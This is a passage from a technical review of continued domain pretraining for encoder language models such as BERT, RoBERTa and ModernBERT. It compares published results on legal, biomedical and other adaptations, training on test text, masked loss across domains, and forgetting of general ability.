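Continued training helped less when the model received more of each opinion as input. When Stammbach fine-tuned on 512 tokens per opinion, continued training added 4.7 points to the base model's SCOTUS score and 4.0 to the large model's. With 8,192 tokens, it added 2.2 and 0.7. Longer input apparently supplied some of the same information as domain training. This resembles the 2020 result on RCT, where the benefit shrank as the number of labels grew.

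### Two medical versions of ModernBERT

Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, adapted the same two models to medicine in two phases. The first made three passes over 53.5 billion tokens, nearly all from biomedical papers but including 2.8 billion from clinical text. The second made three more passes over the clinical text alone, with the masking rate lowered from 30% to 15%. Training resumed from a checkpoint saved before ModernBERT's developers reduced the learning rate in the final stretch of its training. The *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) models started from the same checkpoint. Before any climate training, it averaged 73.5 on nine climate tasks, compared with 72.7 for the public release.

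*Clinical ModernBERT* trained its encoder differently, on 13 billion tokens of paper abstracts, hospital notes, and medical codes with their descriptions. It masked medical terms more often than other words and began training on passages of 128 tokens.

Sounack and colleagues tested both adapted models against plain ModernBERT. Besides ChemProt, the tasks were to identify 14 conditions in hospital notes (Phenotype), changes described in chest X-ray reports (Change of State), details such as smoking and occupation (Social History), and names and other identifying details (De-identification). These are median F1 scores over five seeds:

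| Task | ModernBERT base | BioClinical base | Clinical ModernBERT (base) | ModernBERT large | BioClinical large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 89.5 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phenotype | 48.4 | 58.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 60.8 |
| Change of State | 94.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Social History | 53.1 | 58.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
| De-identification | 78.3 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 |

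BioClinical ModernBERT beat plain ModernBERT in all ten comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points for the base model and 1.6 for the large one. In the legal study, by contrast, the large model gained more than the base model on CaseHOLD and BarExam QA. The published medians for BioClinical ModernBERT come without any measure of spread, so differences as small as the 0.4 points on ChemProt are hard to interpret.

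Clinical ModernBERT scored below plain ModernBERT on three of the five tasks, including a 34-point drop on de-identification. In its developers' own tests, it had beaten ModernBERT on every task, including de-identification on the 2006 records that Alsentzer and colleagues had used, where F1 rose from 95.7 to 96.5. Sounack and colleagues point to the short training passages as a possible weakness, but they also noticed that the published configuration file describes an ordinary BERT design instead of ModernBERT's. A fault of that kind seems more likely to have caused the 34-point drop than anything the model learned from medical text.

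The de-identification result also bears on Alsentzer and colleagues' suspicion that placeholder symbols in the training notes had hurt their model. Sounack and colleagues included some records with realistic invented details, and the base model's score rose by 4.4 points. This is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because more than 95% of their clinical text still came from the hospital collections with placeholders, and they didn't train a comparison model without the records that had invented details.

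### The case for starting from scratch

Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, challenged all of these projects' assumption that general text is a useful starting point. They argued that it isn't for a field with plenty of its own text. General training should help most when domain text is scarce and resembles the general text, and biomedicine meets neither condition. The abstracts they collected from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, contained 3.2 billion words, about as many as BERT's entire training set.

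Their second argument concerns vocabulary. A model that continues from BERT normally keeps BERT's tokens, which split "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven ("ace", "ty", "lt", "ran", "sf", "eras" and "e"). These pieces have nothing to do with enzymes, so the model must use some of its capacity to learn what they mean together. BERT's vocabulary also made the inputs 17% to 40% longer than a PubMed vocabulary did, depending on the dataset. Finally, the result of training a neural network depends partly on its starting weights, so even long training on medical text may not fully undo a poor start.

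Gu and colleagues built PubMedBERT, a model of BERT's smaller size, from PubMed abstracts alone. They compared it with BioBERT and others on BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets that averages the scores over six types of task. PubMedBERT scored higher than BioBERT on 11 of the 13. They also varied the ingredients:

| General text first? | Vocabulary | Total computing | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
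| Yes (BioBERT) | General | Full | 80.34 |
| Yes | PubMed | Full | 80.03 |
| No | PubMed | Half | 80.23 |
| No (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | Full | 81.16 |

With the same total computing, the model trained without general text did best. With half the computing, it roughly matched BioBERT. This is a serious challenge to continued pretraining, because the model in the second row started with general text and a medical vocabulary, and still did worse.

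However, the margins depend partly on very small test sets. Each type of task counts for a sixth of the BLURB score, and the sentence similarity task, which has only 20 test pairs, accounts for 0.46 of PubMedBERT's 0.82-point lead over BioBERT. One set of 140 yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.71 of its 1.13-point lead over the model in the second row. PubMedBERT's gains over BioBERT on ChemProt and a drug interaction dataset, 1.1 and 1.5 points, are more reliable because both test sets have thousands of items. The masking method also affected the score. PubMedBERT was trained with whole words hidden, and a version trained with separate fragments hidden scored 79.62, lower than BioBERT.

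The comparison also depends on whether to count BERT's original training, which is part of BioBERT's "full" budget even though anyone can download BERT for free. BioBERT's second stage took only half of that budget, the same amount of computing as the PubMed model in the third row used in total. For a group that would otherwise download BERT, the fair comparison is between BioBERT and that PubMed model, which tie.

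### Why law came out differently

Contrary to PubMedBERT's result, Stammbach reports that models trained from scratch scored lower on SCOTUS and CaseHOLD than models that continued from ModernBERT. On SCOTUS, the base-size model trained from scratch also scored lower than plain ModernBERT. The large models rank the same way on the SCOTUS development set, so that comparison doesn't depend on the misprinted test row.

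Two differences between the studies probably explain most of this. The first is how much general training each from-scratch model missed. PubMedBERT was trained on 3.2 billion words of abstracts instead of BERT's 3.3 billion words of general text. The legal model was trained on about 13 billion words of opinions instead of 2 trillion tokens of general text. Stammbach also offers this explanation, and allows that training from scratch on a much larger legal collection might still catch up.

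The second is vocabulary. Stammbach split the SCOTUS training texts into tokens with three tokenizers. ModernBERT's sequences were only 1.9% longer than the legal tokenizer's, and RoBERTa's were 3.7% longer. These differences are small compared with the 17% to 40% in biomedicine, so a legal vocabulary could help little, since judges write mostly in ordinary words, even when they use them in unusual ways.

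The exception was retrieval, where the base model trained from scratch did better than the other base models on both LePaRD and BarExam QA. Among the large models, the continued one did best on both tasks after fine-tuning, but when Stammbach ran LePaRD without fine-tuning, the models trained from scratch scored higher at both sizes (11.1% against 8.9% for base, and 11.3% against 10.0% for large). Stammbach suggests that exact legal wording matters more for search than for classification, especially in smaller models.

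Medical studies in other languages don't produce a clear winner either. *The Word and the Way*, a 2026 study of German medical models, found continued training the most efficient option, training from scratch strong on classification, and a medical vocabulary most useful for recognising names of drugs and diseases. In French, according to Touchent and de la Clergerie, a medical model that continued from a general one was competitive with a model trained from scratch on more text, at a fraction of the cost. (They built the cheaper model.)

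In *moBERTo*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) adapted ModernBERT, which had been trained mostly on English, to Portuguese. They continued its training on 60 billion tokens in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the same text. The average score for ranking search results, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.386 for plain ModernBERT, 0.500 after continued training and 0.452 for the model trained from scratch. On documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the continued model scored 0.617 and the from-scratch model 0.141, because only the continued model had ever trained on long passages. The from-scratch model was slightly better at classifying documents and recognising names. Continued training also lowered ModernBERT's average on a standard English benchmark from 0.830 to 0.771.

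Laitz and colleagues also showed that a model can take on a new vocabulary without being retrained from scratch. They swapped in a Portuguese tokenizer and built the starting vector for each new token from the vectors of the old tokens that spell it. Recognition of names in legal text improved from 0.837 to 0.871, and search ranking from 0.500 to 0.512. Long-document search slipped to 0.586 and the English score to 0.713. When they instead gave new tokens the vectors of unrelated English tokens, long-document search dropped to 0.504.

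### When training on the task's own text backfires

The sharpest challenge to TAPT came from Shi and Lipani (2023), in *Don't Stop Pretraining? Make Prompt-based Fine-tuning Powerful Learner*. They ran TAPT on RoBERTa-large for eight single-sentence tasks and eight sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels, TAPT improved scores on six of the single-sentence tasks by 0.2 to 1.2 points and left one unchanged. It lowered scores on six of the eight pair tasks, usually by about a point but by 4.6 on one.

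Shi and Lipani then tried prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns the task into a blank to fill. For a film review, the program might add "It was ___" and train the model to predict "great" or "terrible". The model reuses the layer that predicted hidden words, so it needs no new classification layer. With hand-designed prompts and all the labels, TAPT lowered the score on 11 of the 16 tasks, even though it trains the same layer that prompt-based fine-tuning reuses. With 16 labels per class, it lowered the score on ten. (The paper's text gives 12, but its table shows ten.) The losses were concentrated in the sentence-pair tasks, where they averaged 9.5 points over two kinds of prompt. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 50.7%.

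The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment with RoBERTa-base and more unlabelled text, TAPT followed by prompt-based fine-tuning raised F1 from 52.4 to 60.3 on Yelp reviews and from 51.2 to 56.8 on Amazon reviews. The content of the training text seems to matter more. The worst single-sentence result was on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, where TAPT lowered the score by 10.7 points even with ordinary fine-tuning and all the labels. CoLA's text includes ungrammatical sentences, so masked training on it raises the probability of the errors that the model must later detect. Sentence pairs may cause a similar problem, because TAPT joined the two sentences into one passage and trained the model to predict words in each from the other, even when the sentences contradicted each other. Shi and Lipani didn't test either explanation.

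Writing the prompt and a predicted answer into the text before masked training raised accuracy on one pair task, QNLI, from 64.2% to 84.3%, whereas ordinary TAPT had lowered it to 55.0%. On the single-sentence tasks, adding only the prompts gave no gain on average, and adding only the answers gave little.

Continued training also had less room to help on these tasks than on the legal and medical ones. Most of them use short passages of general English, which RoBERTa had already seen in quantity, so further training could teach it little new language to offset any harm. Court opinions and hospital notes differ much more from general text, and the models in those studies trained on whole documents of the kind they would later process.

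### Training on the text of the test

Some of the reported gains may come from masked training on the test set's text, which is often public even though the labels stay secret until the final evaluation. Gururangan and colleagues objected to this practice in 2020, noting that a competing method with a higher score on IMDB had trained on the test reviews.

*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) measured whether TAPT on the test texts inflates scores. For each of 25 classification tasks, Dubey drew a test set of 50 to 500 texts, an equally large set of other unlabelled texts, and 50 or 100 labelled examples. Dubey applied TAPT to one copy of the model using the test texts and to a second using the other texts, and left a third without TAPT. Dubey then fine-tuned all three on the same labelled examples and evaluated them on the same test set.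 This was repeated 20 to 100 times per task with BERT and with GPT-2, which is trained to predict the next word.

TAPT on unrelated text raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the setup. Using the test texts instead changed accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. The average bias was less than one point on every task. Repeated draws were essential because, by Dubey's calculation, a single draw per task would have given a 47% chance of finding a clear bias in one direction or the other where the full data showed none.

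This result is somewhat reassuring for ordinary TAPT, but GPT-2 made only one or two passes over the texts, compared with 100 in the 2020 experiments, and Dubey doesn't claim that the result holds for every task. A model could also improve on one benchmark's kind of text without improving on the text people want to use it on. Something like this may have happened with patents. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) reports that a patent-trained encoder beat ModernBERT on three of four datasets, but an older model stayed ahead on one of the four, perhaps because the older model was trained on text from the US patent office.

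The same concern applies to the medical results. BioClinical ModernBERT gained most on Phenotype and Social History, whose notes come from collections that were also in its training text. On X-ray reports from a hospital outside that text, the base model gained only 1.1 points. But overlap doesn't guarantee a large gain. The model also trained on PubMed, the source of ChemProt's abstracts, and its ChemProt score hardly changed.

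Dubey's experiments are least informative about the legal citation tasks, where, unlike in a sentiment task, the training text may contain the answers. In LePaRD, the right answer is the passage that a judge went on to cite, and a collection of all US court opinions may well contain the question and the answer side by side. CaseHOLD may have the same problem. Masked training could then teach a model some of the answers directly, which would inflate its lead over plain ModernBERT, though not over the models trained from scratch on the same opinions. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) adapted ModernBERT to Czech law and, as a precaution, removed every decision in its labelled dataset from the 300,000 or so used for masked training, but Stammbach describes no such step.

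## Loss on held-out text from old and new domains

Task scores are a slow and noisy way to measure how continued pretraining changed a model. Masked loss is easier to measure because it needs no labels or further training, only text kept out of the second stage, and it works as easily on the old domain as on the new one. Gururangan and colleagues used it in an appendix to their 2020 paper to compare RoBERTa and the four adapted models on five kinds of text.

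### Five models on five samples

Each row below is a model and each column a sample of text. The general sample is the stand-in for RoBERTa's unreleased training corpus.

| Model | General | Biomedical | Computer science | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Biomedical | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Computer science | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
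| News | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Reviews | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

Biomedical training had its intended effect, cutting the loss on biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99. On general text, however, the loss rose from 1.19 to 1.63. The exponential of a loss, or perplexity, gives the number of equally likely tokens that would make the choice equally uncertain:

- Biomedical text: $e^{1.32} \approx 3.7$ choices before, $e^{0.99} \approx 2.7$ after
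- General text: $e^{1.19} \approx 3.3$ choices before, $e^{1.63} \approx 5.1$ after

The model's loss therefore rose more on its old domain than it fell on its new one. The computer science model's loss also fell by 0.29 on its own text but rose by 0.63 on general text. The reviews model had the worst tradeoff, with loss falling by 0.17 on reviews and rising by 0.88 on general text.

The four adapted models have 16 scores in total on text from outside their new domains. Fifteen are worse than RoBERTa's, and the biomedical model's score on computer science papers is unchanged. Each sample has at least 50,000 documents, so the choice of documents can't account for much of these differences. However, each domain had only one training run, and a second might shift the smaller differences.

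### Why news got worse and reviews did so much harm

Training on billions of words of news raised RoBERTa's loss on held-out news text slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. RoBERTa's original corpus already contained a large news collection, which left little to learn. This explains why the loss didn't fall, but something else must have caused it to rise.

One possible explanation is that further training weakened RoBERTa's memory of particular articles. The news sample was held out of the second stage of training, but the first stage may have included some of the same articles. If so, RoBERTa's starting loss was lower than it would have been on unseen articles, and further training on other articles would erase part of that advantage.

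The other possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. RoBERTa's original training ended with tiny steps, which let the weights settle. Gururangan and colleagues raised the rate again, to a peak of 0.0005 after about 750 steps, and then lowered it gradually. Large steps can move the weights away from where they settled, whatever the training text.

*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) tests this directly by raising a next-word model's learning rate again while keeping the text the same. The loss still rose at first. In a later version of the test, in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), the restart alone raised the loss by up to 0.1, compared with 0.35 when the text also changed. The 0.1 rise is close to the 0.08 rise on news, but it is a peak during training, whereas the 2020 losses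 were measured at the end. The 2020 paper has no run that restarts RoBERTa on its original corpus, so its results can't separate the effect of the restart from forgetting.

The restart is a poor explanation for the differences between the four models, because they all used the same schedule. If it raised loss equally everywhere, it added at most about 0.19, because the news model's loss rose by no more than that on any sample. Most of the biomedical model's 0.44 rise on general text would then come from the change of text.

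A second experiment on RoBERTa casts some doubt on that ceiling. In *CALM*, Arumae and Bhatia (2020) continued training the model on biomedical articles. Its perplexity fell from 4.28 to 2.70 on biomedical text but rose from 1.89 to 7.66 on general text. When they instead trained on a mixture with more than four times as much general text as biomedical text, general perplexity still rose to 3.95. In terms of loss, the increases on general text are 1.40 and 0.74, so the mixture prevented only about half of the increase.

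Again, either the restart or lost memory could be responsible. The general test documents came from public collections that RoBERTa had trained on, and a perplexity of 1.89 is suspiciously low. But the size of the steps clearly matters. When Arumae and Bhatia trained on biomedical text alone with a different schedule and much smaller steps in the lower layers, general perplexity rose only to 3.97, though biomedical perplexity fell only to 3.09 instead of 2.70. Developers of newer encoders can avoid part of the problem by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, and *Climate-ModernBERT* gives this reason for its choice of starting point.

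The reviews model is also unusual in having the highest loss of the five on every sample except its own. Gururangan and colleagues note that reviews are much shorter than the other documents. Reviews average about 85 tokens, news articles 560 and scientific papers at least 2,800, based on the total tokens and documents in each collection. Masking 15% of an average review leaves about 72 tokens to predict from. Training on such short passages provides few examples of distant context, and the weights that represent later positions get few updates while the rest of the network changes.

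Differences in vocabulary don't explain the results well. Reviews share more of their common words with news than with scientific papers, yet the reviews model's loss rose most on news, by 1.19. The news model's loss on reviews rose by only 0.06. Vocabulary overlap between two domains is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

The difference could be due to the length of the reviews, their narrow style, or noisier training steps from averaging over fewer predictions. These explanations can't be separated using the table because all three factors changed together. An easy check would be to join reviews into long passages or cut papers into 85-token pieces.

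### Russian laws and court decisions

Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026), in *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, tested masked prediction more carefully, though only on the new domain. They continued training a Russian ModernBERT on 304,382 legislative documents for about 16 passes, then tested it on 1,031 fragments of court decisions, which came from a different source and are a different type of document.

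For each fragment they hid the same tokens from both models, and they repeated the test with five random choices of hidden tokens. This removes one source of noise, since a fragment is much harder if the hidden word is a surname than if it is "court". They also varied the maximum length of the input:

| Maximum tokens | Original model | After legislation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.775 | 0.665 | 0.109 |
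| 2,048 | 0.550 | 0.479 | 0.071 |
| 8,192 | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.066 |

The adapted model had the lower loss in all 15 comparisons. At 8,192 tokens the effective number of choices fell from 1.67 to 1.57, a small but real improvement. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only the choice of hidden tokens, not variation across court decisions or training runs. Court decisions quote legislation, and Litvak and colleagues didn't check for close paraphrases between the two collections, so some of the gain may come from passages the model had already seen.

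The second test was to find legal spans (stretches of text belonging to one of five categories) after fine-tuning. The original model's F1 was 99.85 and the adapted model's was 99.82.

The two measurements differ, but this is weak evidence of a conflict because the original model had only 0.15 points left to gain and each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. Litvak and colleagues also found that all but 26 of the 53,686 test spans (99.95%) appeared in the training examples with the same wording and category. Both models could do well by recognising familiar strings, so the test has almost no power to detect better legal language modelling.

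Nor did Litvak and colleagues measure loss on general Russian. Their study gives decent evidence of an intended effect and none about forgetting.

### What else changes the loss

Masked loss depends on the test as well as on the model. The Russian results show this for length: the original model's loss fell by a third when the limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens, with no change to its weights. (The longer inputs also added new tokens to predict, so extra context may not deserve all the credit.)

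Two studies report quite different losses for the original RoBERTa on biomedical papers from the same collection. Gururangan and colleagues (2020) report 1.32, while *Lifelong Pretraining* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.99 on passages of at most 128 tokens. The shorter passages probably account for much of the gap, which is twice as large as the reduction in loss that Gururangan and colleagues report from biomedical training.

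The masking rate matters even more. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 15%, 40% and 80% of tokens hidden and measured perplexities of 17.7, 69.4 and 1,141. Accuracy on MNLI was 84.2%, 84.5% and 80.8%. The 40% model had about four times the perplexity of the 15% model but was slightly more accurate on MNLI. A loss for ModernBERT, which trained with 30% of tokens hidden, therefore can't be compared with one for RoBERTa unless both models are evaluated on the same test.

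Tokenizers can make rare words look easier to predict than common ones. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The whole word may be hard to guess from the sentence, but "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible. Medical text is full of rare words that are split this way, so part of a fall in biomedical loss may come from learning how drug names are spelled rather than what the drugs do. A model with its own medical vocabulary, such as PubMedBERT, also has a loss on a different scale from BERT's.

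These problems largely disappear when two models with the same tokenizer predict the same hidden tokens in the same passages, so comparisons down a column of the 2020 table are much safer than comparisons along a row. For example, RoBERTa's loss of 2.10 on reviews may be due more to the shortness of reviews than to how well RoBERTa learned their language.

### Lower loss without better results

Even a fair comparison of losses may not predict task results. In the 2020 experiments, higher loss roughly went with lower task scores. Mismatched models whose loss rose a lot on a domain mostly scored below plain RoBERTa on that domain's tasks, while the news model, whose loss rose only slightly on reviews and computer science papers, did not clearly score worse on tasks in those domains. However, the sizes of the changes did not match. Computer science training more than doubled the effective number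 of choices on news, from 2.9 to 6.8, but lowered the AGNews score by only 0.4 points.

Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four research fields in turn, starting with biomedicine. With replay of some earlier text, the final model had a higher biomedical loss than without replay (1.74 against 1.65), but it scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on two biomedical tasks. Those gains are about the size of the variation between seeds, so the higher loss does not appear to have hurt the task scores.

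In long training runs, masked loss can keep improving while task results get worse. Sugiura, Nakayama and Oda (2025), in *llm-jp-modernbert*, trained a Japanese encoder from scratch for 500,000 steps. Its masked loss kept improving, but its average on three language tasks fell from 90.1 after 50,000 steps to 89.5 at the end. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a similar pattern in encoders that predict hidden symbols in written chemical formulas. As one model trained for longer, its loss fell even on the molecules used in the tasks. But when the encoder was frozen and only a simple final layer was trained on labels, results tended to get worse on 26 of 36 tasks. Chemical formulas differ from prose, but this result rules out the explanation that the loss was measured on the wrong kind of input.

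One reason for the gap is that masked loss depends on both the encoder and the word-prediction layer, which most applications discard. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an encoder fine-tuned to find private details in text. When its original prediction layer was restored, its masked loss was 11.15, up from 1.21 before fine-tuning. A loss of 11.15 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 70,000 tokens, yet the model still worked as a tagger. Adding masked training on ordinary text reduced the loss to 9.28, but the best resulting tagger scored 0.4 points lower than the existing one.

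Continued pretraining keeps the prediction layer in use, so it shouldn't cause a mismatch that severe, but it can still distort the layer. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied next-word models trained further on Korean text. Each training step slightly lowers the scores of tokens other than the correct one, so the scores of tokens that never appear in the new text are repeatedly lowered. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, magnifies these small but consistent changes into full-sized steps. When Han and colleagues froze the output weights with the weakest training signal, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five of their six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well.

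Nobody has shown that the same share applies to masked encoders. If some of the rise in RoBERTa's loss on general text comes from this, the model may now assign certain words lower probability while still processing them well. But RoBERTa uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict hidden ones, so the drift could also damage its handling of those words after fine-tuning. Unlike masked loss, retesting the model on general tasks can distinguish these cases.

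## Retests of general ability after domain training

To retest an encoder's general ability, researchers fine-tune the original model and the adapted one on the same general task and compare the scores. Three studies did this between 2020 and 2022, and their results differ on how much general ability an encoder loses through domain training.

### Large losses, small losses and almost none

Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on 2.45 billion words of biomedical abstracts and hospital notes. They then fine-tuned the models on two pairs of tasks. In SQuAD 2.0 the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, or recognises that the passage has none, and emrQA asks similar questions about patient records. SNLI asks whether one sentence about an everyday scene follows from another,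 and MedNLI does the same with clinical statements. These are means of three fine-tuning runs, with F1 for the question tasks and accuracy for the other two:

| Model | Medical training | SQuAD 2.0 | SNLI | emrQA | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 75.5 | 90.5 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| BERT | Yes | 74.6 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa | No | 81.8 | 91.4 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 76.3 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
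| DistilBERT | No | 69.2 | 89.7 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 68.4 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 78.3 |

After domain training, RoBERTa lost 5.5 points on SQuAD and gained 2.9 on MedNLI, while BERT lost only 0.9 on SQuAD. All three models lost about two points on SNLI. Scores on the general tasks varied little between fine-tuning runs, so random variation between runs can't explain most of these drops.

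Rongali and colleagues also trained the models on hospital notes alone, about a fifth as much text, and this time BERT forgot more than RoBERTa. BERT's SQuAD score fell by 6.0 points (75.6 to 69.6) and RoBERTa's by 3.0 (81.8 to 78.8). This counts against the idea that RoBERTa forgot more after training on the larger text because it had learned more general English to begin with. However, the researchers made only one adapted model for each setting, so the reversal may come from the notes, the models or chance in the domain training.

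Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, found that BioBERT scored lower than BERT on eight of the nine tests of general English in GLUE. They also trained RoBERTa on about four billion tokens of biomedical articles. Its average on five GLUE tasks fell from 87.6 to 83.0, and its F1 for recognising names in news articles fell from 90.1 to 87.4. It lost only 1.5 points on SQuAD 1.1, an easier version of SQuAD in which every question has an answer. Arumae and Bhatia's first report of this work included a test on the order of events in a text, on which the score fell from 79.6 to 71.5. The same training raised F1 on two biomedical tasks by a little under two points each.

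Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022). They trained RoBERTa and BERT on 100,000 abstracts of physics papers, in five stages of 20,000, then fine-tuned the models to recognise the emotion in a tweet and to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks). RoBERTa lost 0.5 points on the tweets and 0.7 on QNLI, and BERT lost 0.6 and 0.4.

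### Fragile tasks and sturdy ones

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, trained RoBERTa on web pages about manufacturing and retested it on GLUE, which gives a second set of scores to compare with BioBERT's:

| GLUE task | BERT | BioBERT | RoBERTa | ManufactuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 57.8 | 37.8 | 63.6 | 49.5 |
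| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 65.0 | 60.3 | 78.7 | 68.6 |
| SST-2 (is the film review positive?) | 92.1 | 89.7 | 94.8 | 91.4 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 90.8 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with far more labels) | 84.0 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| STS-B (how similar are the sentences?) | 88.1 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 89.8 |
| QQP (are the questions duplicates?) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
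| MRPC (are the sentences paraphrases?) | 86.7 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 87.3 |

Armingaud and Besançon left out the ninth task, WNLI, following common practice. BioBERT scored 28% on its two-way questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the score probably reflects a quirk of the dataset more than a lost ability.

The two adapted models started from different pretrained encoders and were trained on text from different fields, yet their losses across tasks followed nearly the same order. CoLA scores fell the most by far, followed by RTE and SST-2, while QQP scores barely changed. Armingaud and Besançon took RoBERTa's scores from its developers' paper instead of running the tests again, so different fine-tuning settings may account for some of ManufactuBERT's losses. That explanation doesn't apply to BioBERT's losses, because Arumae and colleagues tested both of their models themselves.

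Arumae and colleagues then limited their own experiments to the five GLUE tasks on which BioBERT had lost most, so their GLUE average exaggerates the overall loss on general English. Cossu and colleagues happened to choose QNLI, the only task the two studies share, and scores on it fell little in both. BioBERT lost only 1.0 point even after training on billions of words of biomedical text, and BERT lost 0.4 after training on the physics abstracts.

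CoLA was also the worst single-sentence task for TAPT, where ungrammatical sentences in the training text were an obvious possible cause. Published biomedical articles contain few such sentences, so CoLA's fragility here may have another cause. Cossu and colleagues ran small tests using simple classifiers on the models' sentence vectors. After training on physics abstracts, RoBERTa's scores fell for detecting that two neighbouring words had been swapped (90.8% to 85.9%), that one word in a sentence didn't belong (68.7% to 62.5%) and that two clauses were in the wrong order (73.9% to 70.1%). BERT's scores fell three to five points on the same tests. But both models improved slightly at predicting a sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical structure. The training therefore seems to have made normal and odd sentences harder to tell apart without erasing grammatical information in general.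 Perhaps a model trained on physics text represents all everyday sentences as slightly unusual, which would make a real error harder to detect.

### How much fine-tuning repairs

A retest can also miss damage, because fine-tuning updates the whole encoder and may teach it again what domain training had weakened. Cossu and colleagues' results allow a check on this, because they tested the same models with full fine-tuning, with a single pass over the labelled data, and with the encoder frozen so that only a final classifier could learn. These are the changes in accuracy after all five stages of physics abstracts, in points:

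| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | One pass | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QNLI | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| BERT, QNLI | −0.4 | −1.1 | −4.4 |
| RoBERTa, tweets | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| BERT, tweets | −0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

The losses are roughly three to ten times as large with the encoder frozen as after full fine-tuning. Cossu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on ten other tasks, such as sorting questions by type or telling opinions from facts. Their table shows lower scores in 19 of the 20 comparisons, with an average loss of about 2.5 points for RoBERTa and 2.7 for BERT, although they saw no clear signs of forgetting.

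Testing with a frozen encoder probably overstates forgetting. Domain training may rearrange information in the vectors so that a simple classifier can no longer pick it out, even though it is still there. Testing with full fine-tuning, however, hides losses that would matter to someone who uses the vectors directly, for example to compare documents.

If fine-tuning repairs some of the damage from domain training, that would help explain why scores fall more on RTE and CoLA, which have only a few thousand labelled examples each, than on MNLI and QQP, which have hundreds of thousands. But RoBERTa didn't recover on SQuAD 2.0 after Rongali and colleagues' medical training, even though that dataset has about 130,000 training questions.

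### Amount of text and size of steps

Rongali and colleagues and Cossu and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, so it can't explain the gap between their results. The amount of text is a more likely explanation. If the abstracts average 200 words, 100,000 of them contain 20 million words, less than a hundredth of the medical collection. The physics training apparently changed the models too little to help or harm them much. Even on sorting abstracts by subject, BERT gained only 0.9 points and RoBERTa gained nothing when Cossu and colleagues trained them on all the abstracts at once and then fine-tuned them for the task.

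Among longer runs, however, more text doesn't always lead to more forgetting. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, trained several encoders on text by software developers, such as bug reports and forum posts, and retested them on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. RoBERTa-base's average fell from 64.8 to 60.2 after 3.3 billion tokens but was 63.6 after 11.7 billion. BERT-base's average fell from 59.3 to 55.1, then rose to 57.7.

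The likely reason is the learning rate. The two scores for each of these models come from a single run, in which the learning rate was still close to its peak at 3.3 billion tokens and had dropped to a tenth of that by the end. Some of the early loss of general ability was therefore temporary, like the brief rise in masked loss when researchers restart a model's learning rate without changing its text.

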